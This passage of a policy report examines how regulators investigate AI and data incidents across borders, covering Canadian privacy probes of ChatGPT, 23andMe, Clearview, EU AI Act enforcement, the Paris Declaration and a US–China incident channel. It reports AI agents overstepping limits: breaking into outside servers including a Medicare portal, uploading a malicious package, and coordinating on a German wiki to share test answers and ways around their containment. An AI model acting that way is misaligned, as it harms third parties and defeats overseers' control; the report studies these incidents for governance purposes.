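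The regulators considered the safeguards that OpenAI had added during the investigation, chiefly a tool that finds and masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training, but they had to rely on the company's account of how well this worked. They seem to have differed over how firmly to say that the new measures were in place. In the federal version of their shared summary, Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, OpenAI "has already put in place" the measures. In the Alberta version, which accompanies the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), OpenAI "has indicated" that it has done so.

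The Canadian inquiry took three years, whereas Italy's regulator, acting alone, obtained changes to ChatGPT within about a month in 2023. The delay did limited damage in Canada because OpenAI's training was ongoing and the company had kept the datasets. A single agent incident would leave much less to examine after three years.

### Why the same facts produced different outcomes

All four offices found the complaint justified, or "well-founded" in Canadian terms. They then had to decide whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. "Conditionally resolved" means the regulator accepts the company's changes and promises, provided the company keeps them.

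| Office | Can it issue binding orders? | Outcome in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | No | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Yes | Unresolved, because of consent |
| Alberta | Yes | Unresolved, because of consent |
| Quebec | Yes | Consent and retention unresolved; purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; no finding on openness or accuracy |

The federal law lets a company rely on implied consent if the information is not sensitive and people would reasonably expect the use. OpenAI's early training met neither condition. The federal office accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent in future, because the new filter removes much of the sensitive material and the public now knows more about how companies train AI models.

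British Columbia and Alberta could not adopt this reasoning, because their laws list the situations in which a person counts as having consented without saying so. Apart from a provision for insurance and similar plans, the person must have voluntarily given the information to the company for that purpose, or have received notice and a reasonable chance to refuse. Neither was true of people whose forum posts OpenAI had scraped. Better filtering does not change that, and the two offices concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the scraped data. They limited their ruling on consent to training done in the same way as for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and declined to judge later models.

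Quebec's regulator separately objected that OpenAI had not properly told visitors to the free web version that it would train on their chats. The regulator thought this use should be off unless a user turned it on. OpenAI argued that its training fell under Quebec's exception for journalistic, historical or genealogical material. The regulator accepted that the exception might cover articles licensed from news publishers, but not everything on the web.

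The three provincial offices can issue binding orders, but none did. White reported in *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws* that the regulators made recommendations instead of imposing penalties because OpenAI had cooperated. British Columbia and Alberta found a breach that OpenAI could not repair, and for now they are only monitoring the company's promises. Quebec reserved the right to issue orders later.

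Those promises fall well short of what the offices first recommended. The offices had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources full of personal information, such as social media, and to "untrain" its models or show that this was impossible. OpenAI disagreed with their findings but promised clearer notices to users, a fuller public explanation of its data sources, more readable data exports, controls on retired datasets and quarterly progress reports. Its last deadline was 6 November 2026.

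The federal office had good reason to settle, because it can only make recommendations and has to go to court if a company refuses them. It took Facebook to court after a joint investigation with British Columbia's office, and the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case in March 2026, almost seven years after the two offices published their findings. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, the federal commissioner, Dufresne (2026), said that OpenAI's measures would address the concerns his office had identified under the federal law, and called for that law to be modernised.

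In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the Canadian law professor Scassa (2026) says she thinks the federal office stretched the law. She writes that implied consent is often a convenient fiction, but here it "moves closer to fantasy", because nobody whose posts were scraped agreed to anything. She mostly blames the outdated statute and sees value in a negotiated result. She also thinks the split sets back joint investigations, which Canadian regulators had used to develop common interpretations of their laws.

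Scassa is right that a company now faces four answers instead of one. But the four offices had the same evidence and published their reasoning side by side, so readers can see that the split over consent comes from the wording of the statutes, and legislators who want the outcomes to match can see which provisions to change. If the offices had investigated separately, it would have been unclear whether British Columbia's office had simply seen different documents from the federal one.

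### 23andMe: one breach, two countries, one fine

The investigation of 23andMe crossed a national border. Between April and September 2023, a hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to log in to about 18,000 accounts at the American genetic-testing company. The hacker then used a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives to reach information about almost 7 million people, including about 320,000 in Canada and 155,592 in the United Kingdom.

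On 10 June 2024, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced a joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe. According to the Canadian office's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), the two had a memorandum of understanding under section 23.1 of Canada's federal privacy law and Article 50 of the UK GDPR. Those provisions let them cooperate with foreign counterparts, but each office still had to investigate under its own law.

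The ICO and the Canadian office shared the fact-finding and sent 23andMe a single preliminary report, which contained the Canadian office's recommendations and the changes that the ICO provisionally required. After that, the two offices followed separate procedures, and the commissioners reached separate conclusions. The ICO held an oral hearing on 30 April 2025 because British law gives a company the chance to respond before a fine. The offices announced their results together on 17 June 2025, a year and a week after the investigation began.

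Comparing notes also revealed that 23andMe had given the two regulators different information. In December 2023 the company told the Canadian office that the hacker had reached raw DNA data and that the worldwide total was nearly 7 million. It did not send the same update to the ICO, an omission it later called unintentional. The ICO's last figure, from October, was 77,412 people in Britain, about half the true number. 23andMe corrected this on 24 June 2024, two weeks after the regulators announced the joint investigation.

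However, the two regulators together could not get everything they asked for. 23andMe withheld some of its internal incident logs and the forensic report on the breach, citing Canadian, British and American rules that protect legal advice and material prepared for litigation. It was also slow to answer, blaming staff cuts and other lawsuits, and some of its answers had so little detail that the regulators had to ask again. An AI developer that expects lawsuits after an agent incident could have its lawyers commission the internal investigation and then make the same confidentiality claim. Raw logs should be harder to protect in this way than a report written for lawyers, but an investigator would probably have to argue this in court.

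The regulators agreed that 23andMe's security was inadequate. The company required only a password to log in, and it missed several warning signs during the attack. The ICO fined it £2.31 million, about £15 for each person affected in Britain. Canada had twice as many victims, but its federal commissioner has no power to issue fines or orders. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's announcement of the findings, *Data breach at 23andMe is a reminder to all organizations* (2025), presented the British fine as evidence that international cooperation works. The claim is fair about the sharing of evidence, but the fine punished only breaches of British law.

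The fine also came late, after 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy in the United States in March 2025 and its creditors were already competing for its assets. The two offices wrote to the official overseeing the bankruptcy to explain what British and Canadian law required of anyone who bought the customers' data. They also promised to send the buyer their report, which was probably the most useful thing they could do for the people affected.

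### Clearview: a joint inquiry and years of litigation

Clearview AI, another American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet into a database that police forces and other customers can search to identify someone. In July 2020 the ICO and Australia's privacy regulator opened a joint investigation, which ended in November 2021. Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it held, but did not fine it. The ICO announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million, then reduced it to £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered Clearview to delete British residents' data.

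In 2023 an Australian tribunal agreed that the country's privacy law applied to Clearview. In August 2024 the regulator decided to take no further action against the company, although it was unclear whether Clearview had deleted the images.

The British case went to court, mainly over whether British law applies. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, according to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW. The tribunal found that Clearview's activities were within the GDPR's territorial reach but outside the subjects it covers, because Clearview's customers were by then foreign police and government agencies and the GDPR does not cover some state activities. The Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling in October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that Clearview's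 processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that working for foreign governments did not exempt the company.

Clearview appealed again, and a three-day hearing in the Court of Appeal began on 19 October 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO, says the appeal raises three questions (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour; if it does, the group argues, the appeal fails. The second is whether Clearview's processing relates to monitoring by its customers. If it does, the third is whether Clearview falls outside the law because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International says that only governments can claim such protection, not their private suppliers. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and argues that an order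 to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

A win for the ICO would not end the case, because the Upper Tribunal sent it back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and deserved the fine. No British court has ruled on that question in the more than six years since the joint inquiry began.

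The four Canadian privacy offices that later examined ChatGPT had also investigated Clearview together. Clearview then challenged them in the courts of three provinces, where each regulator had to defend its own decision. British Columbia's Court of Appeal confirmed in 2026 that the province's regulator had jurisdiction. A court in Alberta also upheld jurisdiction but struck down part of the province's privacy rules because it restricted freedom of expression.

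OpenAI raised similar objections to jurisdiction in Canada, but it negotiated, most likely because it had several million monthly users there. Clearview had stopped serving British and Canadian customers and had little to lose by fighting. Joint investigations therefore seem to work best against companies that a single host authority could already influence, and to add less against companies that have left the market.

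### The agreements behind joint investigations

Like bank supervisors, privacy regulators usually sign bilateral memoranda before they share confidential material. Section 23.1 of the Canadian law lets the federal commissioner share information with a foreign counterpart only under a written arrangement that limits how the information is used and keeps it confidential. The British and Australian regulators had a memorandum, and in the Clearview inquiry they also used a cooperation arrangement that the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of privacy regulators, adopted in 2014. That arrangement is meant for authorities that have no bilateral agreement with each other.

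The Global Privacy Enforcement Network is looser, and membership creates no legal obligation to help. Privacy authorities set it up in 2010, after the OECD recommended closer cooperation. Members share experience and contacts, and in the network's "sweeps" dozens of them check websites or apps for the same problem at the same time. Some also use an alert system to tell one another which companies they are investigating, so that two authorities working on the same case can find out early.

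These agreements mostly let each side share what it already has, so they allow much less than the securities regulators' memorandum. The British and Canadian offices could pool their questions to 23andMe, but neither had power over documents in the United States, and adding a third or fourth host authority would not have helped.

Only the home authority could have filled that gap. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission use its own powers to collect evidence for a foreign agency that is investigating fraud, deception or similar practices. The commission can decline such requests, and the law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. It is also unclear whether an agent's break-in to a foreign server would count as a similar practice. The commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that it considers at least some of these incidents within its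 remit, so a host authority would have some basis for requesting agent records from California.

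## The EU AI Act: incident reports, joint investigations and the first inquiries

The privacy regulators that investigated 23andMe and ChatGPT could rely only on personal data laws, whereas the EU AI Act regulates AI itself. Because American developers sell their models in Europe, the Act lets the European Commission demand records from them and fine them for refusing. The Commission could first use these powers on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By early December it was reportedly close to opening formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers what the two companies' agents did, because the agents were running in tests.

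### Who supervises what

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or running a power grid. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, enforce the rules for most of these systems. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Only the AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules for these models. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

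An agent can fall under both the rules for models and the rules for systems, since it is a system built on a model. In July 2026, the EU changed how the AI Office and national authorities divide supervision by passing an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The AI Office now supervises both the model and the system if the same company makes them. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, banks and courts.

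Suppose countries B and D in the freight case are in the EU. If an independent company built the freight firm's agent on the developer's model, national authorities would supervise the agent. If the developer built the agent too, the AI Office would supervise it, but the freight firm would still answer to B's authority. Either way, the supervisors might not have much to enforce, because an agent that traces late deliveries is probably not high-risk.

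The amending law also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change. Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

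### Reports and joint investigations by national authorities

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of four things:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
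- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days to report an incident after the provider or deployer learns of it, and less for the gravest cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. OpenAI lost evidence about the July attack through routine resets, so a rule like this would be useful for agents, although it applies only after someone has recognised the incident.

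Under Article 74(11), national authorities or the Commission can propose a joint investigation. The national authorities carry it out, with or without the Commission, and the AI Office helps to coordinate. The European Commission's *Article 74* limits these investigations to categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in at least two member states. An agent that broke into one server would not meet this condition, however serious the break-in. Investigators can see the provider's documentation and training data, but they can get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

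There will be little to investigate under this article before December 2027, and it may not see much use after that. Privacy authorities have hardly used the GDPR's joint operations, even though these do not require a serious risk in two countries. Regulators from outside the EU have no role in an Article 74 investigation. Under Article 78, however, the Commission and member states can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement, much as banking supervisors do.

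The July amendments also changed who receives incident reports first. If the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, the provider reports to the AI Office instead of to the country where the harm occurred. The AI Office must then pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. If a developer with a representative in Dublin had such an incident in Lyon, the clause would entitle the Irish authority, but not the French one, to the report.

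National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a suspected breach. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. A dissatisfied host authority cannot force a vote, as it can under the GDPR. This should prevent disputes like those over WhatsApp, but it leaves the authority with less influence.

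### Reports about models

Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article sets no deadline in days for reports. Those deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

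| Type of incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day deadline best fits the agent incidents of 2026. If the Australian Medicare portal had been in Europe, and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, five days after its security team documented it. It emailed Australia on 10 September, 24 days after that deadline would have passed. However, a European report would have gone to the AI Office, and neither Article 55 nor the code's deadlines require a developer to tell the victim.

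The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies more willing to report in doubtful cases. It also means that a report is not evidence of whether the company thinks the Act applies.

### What the AI Office can demand, and from whom

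Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm. A developer can be fined for not answering a request or for refusing access. The AI Office can also interview a company's staff and, according to RANE (2026), withdraw a model from the EU market.

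For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office also has powers that national regulators already had, including on-site inspections. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, it can send a company an ordinary request for information or issue a formal decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. If the company ignores the decision, *Article 75c* allows periodic penalty payments until it complies.

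The Act also covers companies based abroad, so a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to whom the AI Office can send questions. This solves one of the problems Ofcom had with 4chan. The representative probably does not hold the agent records, though, and European inspectors cannot enter an office in San Francisco without American permission. The AI Office therefore depends on the developer's wish to keep selling in Europe, which has been a strong motive for OpenAI before.

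The AI Office is small for this work. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies around the world. In 2016 the European Central Bank had more people than that, on average, supervising each of the largest banks. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

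### Anthropic's tests and the German wiki

At the end of July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. According to Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

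The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 developers received the requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased AI models.

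The next incident became public on 4 September. In May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents had used DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap answers to test questions and tricks for getting around the limits meant to contain them. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed until researchers found the messages in late August. The site's owner told a reporter that it felt like an attack by internet trolls, according to Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*.

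Accounts of the scale differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, counts more than 15,000 edits, while the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, gives about 18,000 messages. AFP describes thousands of agents, and Euractiv describes several hundred. Agents are harder to count than posts because one agent can post under more than one name.

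On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki and that the Commission was looking into it (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). The date of OpenAI's incident report matters because the researchers believed the company had known about the site by June. But it is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all, since thousands of junk posts on an abandoned wiki are a nuisance but hardly serious harm to property.

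### From information requests to likely proceedings

In October the Commission turned its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. When Virkkunen spoke publicly in Dublin five days later, she did not name the companies (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

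Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named them that day. The AI Office sent the requests, which concerned the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen's three topics would also fit the requests of 24 August, so her speeches do not show whether the October requests were new.

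The Commission was still asking questions in November. A spokesperson said the new ones covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from Pour Demain, two other organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The letter urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. It also objected that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

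On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Evidence that they had would strengthen its case, because the duties in Article 55 concern systemic risks to the Union.

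The Commission must send a company preliminary findings and let it reply before imposing a fine, which the company can then challenge in the Court of Justice. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, although the duties already applied. The Hugging Face attack, the wiki posts and Anthropic's first three break-ins all happened before then, so the Commission will probably have to base any fine on a failing that continued after that date, such as poor risk assessment or a misleading reply.

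### The dispute over research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The July amendments did not change this wording, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. EU legislators signed the amendments on 8 July, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

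The Act's definitions support lawyers who think the incidents fall outside it. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research, development or prototyping, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Huxiu argues that the duties to document, test, secure and report therefore begin only at market launch, so they don't apply to an unreleased model. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, draws the same conclusion about the July attack, which he calls the most consequential AI security incident so far.

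The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues, however, that OpenAI had to secure one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and report serious incidents involving it because it was already on sale in Europe. This seems right, since the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. But Sol powered only a small share of the agents in the attack, so if the Commission relied on this argument alone, OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model caused nearly all of the damage.

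A broader argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems, and that lawmakers and lawyers are asking whether the EU should update the law. The wording favours the companies, because the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic never planned to test anything on Hugging Face or the other victims.

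People familiar with the Commission's thinking made a different argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers of models with systemic risk, so the article applies to them, but they can still argue that it covers only the models they have released.

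The answer may depend on how OpenAI built its research model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model developers treat everything a developer builds on the same large initial training run as one model. If the research model shares such a run with a product on sale in Europe, the Commission can argue that the model was already on the market. OpenAI removed some context about the model's training from the published outside review of the attack, but the AI Office can ask for it. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have good reason to challenge them.

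So far the companies have answered the Commission's questions. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv. It could still rely on the exemption later. Some American states have written their laws differently. Huxiu notes that Illinois's AI safety law explicitly covers development, although its main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model.

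### One agent and one cause

The Commission's guidance on incident reports has drawn a different kind of criticism. The amended Act still sets a deadline of 2 August 2025 for this guidance, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns.

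Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system causes an incident in a single event. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose, although nobody had told them to coordinate. Harm can also build up from many small steps. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers gave the model the work as separate tasks that each looked harmless.

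The Act is somewhat broader than the draft. It covers harm that a system causes indirectly, and the duty to report starts once a causal link is reasonably likely. But each provider judges only its own system. If two companies' agents cause harm together, each company can decide that the other's agent was responsible, and the incident might go unreported.

In the 2026 incidents, the number of agents was a bigger problem than the number of companies. All the agents in the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI, so there was no doubt about who should report. The wiki fits the criticism better, because no single post did any harm and a rule applied to one event at a time would miss all of them. The guidance would not have applied to either case, though, because it concerns high-risk systems. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the guidance does not address the separate duty on developers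 of general-purpose models.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complained that outsiders had no clear way to report an incident. The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Outside researchers exposed the German wiki, so these channels may matter as much as the duty on developers.

### How ready the national authorities are

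National authorities will probably find it hard to cooperate. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that member states were struggling to coordinate enforcement across regulators with different structures, approaches and resources. Officials hoped that a single contact point for each country and stronger coordination at EU level would help, but admitted that there was no quick solution.

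The same month, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, told members of the European Parliament that some countries had put their data protection authorities in charge and others had chosen different regulators. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, called structured cooperation between his office, the national authorities and the AI Office "indispensable". He has an interest in a large role for data protection authorities, but his description of the differences between countries matches Bertuzzi's. According to the Hellenic Copyright Organization, the Commission was still warning when enforcement began in August that successful enforcement depended on member states properly designating and funding their authorities.

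This evidence is about preparation, and no cross-border case has yet tested the national authorities. They are in regular contact through an Administrative Cooperation Group, which brings together all the market surveillance authorities, and the member states compared their experience of market surveillance at the AI Board's tenth meeting on 18 November. Both bodies discuss the rules in general, whereas a banking college follows one company for years, so a national authority that needed OpenAI's records would still have to ask the AI Office for them.

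## The Paris Declaration and the US–China incident channel

The EU AI Act lets European officials question American developers, but regulators outside the EU have no role in its joint investigations. Governments tried two wider arrangements in 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and in November nine governments and a group of AI companies signed a declaration in Paris. Neither arrangement gives investigators a right to see an agent's records. An older network of government testing institutes does not either, although its members employ people who could help analyse the records.

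### Who signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. France calls the resulting text the Paris Call, and the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research and policy groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral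 AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the first list.

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made promises to foreign governments that their home government has not endorsed. Australia and Ireland were also missing from the Dutch list, though the declaration remains open to new signatories.

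### What the declaration promises

The last of the declaration's three parts deals with incidents. It opens with a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the sentences that follow are weaker. They call rapid alert systems "essential" but don't commit any signatory to build one or set a deadline for alerts. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, but the text doesn't include a classification. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope could be, which leaves open whether there should be a mechanism at all.

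The declaration covers serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" (a term it does not define) and early signs of serious harm. OpenAI's agents did little damage when they posted on the abandoned German wiki, but their messages could count as an early sign. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, depends on harm. The declaration also envisages information sharing between companies and governments, among governments and among companies.

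The Paris Declaration mentions cross-border harm in part of one sentence. In it, policy makers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including where harm crosses borders, partly to protect the people affected and partly to give AI companies legal certainty. The Medicare breach would probably not count as large-scale, because the known damage was small. Clearer liability would also help only after somebody had established what the agent did, and the declaration does not deal with gathering evidence.

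The firmest promises are elsewhere in the text. Developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way to shut the models down, "including during training and internal use". That wording would cover the experimental agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, which may fall under the AI Act's research exemption. Developers also promise to support evaluation by outsiders, but only where appropriate and proportionate to the risk. Policy makers commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, through which an employee could alert a government months before the company did.

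The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. On incidents, the signatories mostly agree that something would be useful. The urgent priorities also differ slightly between versions. The French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text include verification, which the Canadian text omits. A looser text may have been necessary to get OpenAI and Anthropic to sign, and later talks could build on it. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

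### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept their export controls on chips out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

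Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House announced that Xi and Trump had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about the technology (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible because a White House announcement is not a formal agreement.

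The White House calls the US–China dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says the leaders prefer that term to "artificial intelligence", while China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The wording could affect which incidents the channel covers. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its superintelligence models. If "superintelligence" covers only the most advanced models, an ordinary agent could break into a foreign server without triggering an alert.

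Nobody has publicly defined a reportable incident. Bessent's September remarks suggested that an incident would have to involve national security, and his November remarks suggested that it would have to be serious. The Medicare breach might have met neither standard. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The White House had said the next round of talks would take place by November. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, although Asian and Pacific leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen the next day. Neither government seems to have published any result since. Xi has said he intends to attend the G20 summit in the United States in December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. That visit would give the leaders another chance to settle the details.

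The channel's most plausible use is to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's research agent broke into a Chinese ministry's server while looking for a statistic, the ministry would see an intrusion from the United States and could reasonably suspect American intelligence. A quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares the idea with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

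The US government can make that call only if it knows about the break-in. No federal law clearly requires companies to report one, so the government might first hear about it from China. OpenAI itself took weeks to notice the Medicare breach.

The channel is even less likely to carry evidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that the two countries start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even that. Neither government would readily give the other an agent's transcript, which can reveal how a company trains its models and how to break into a particular system.

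### The testing institutes

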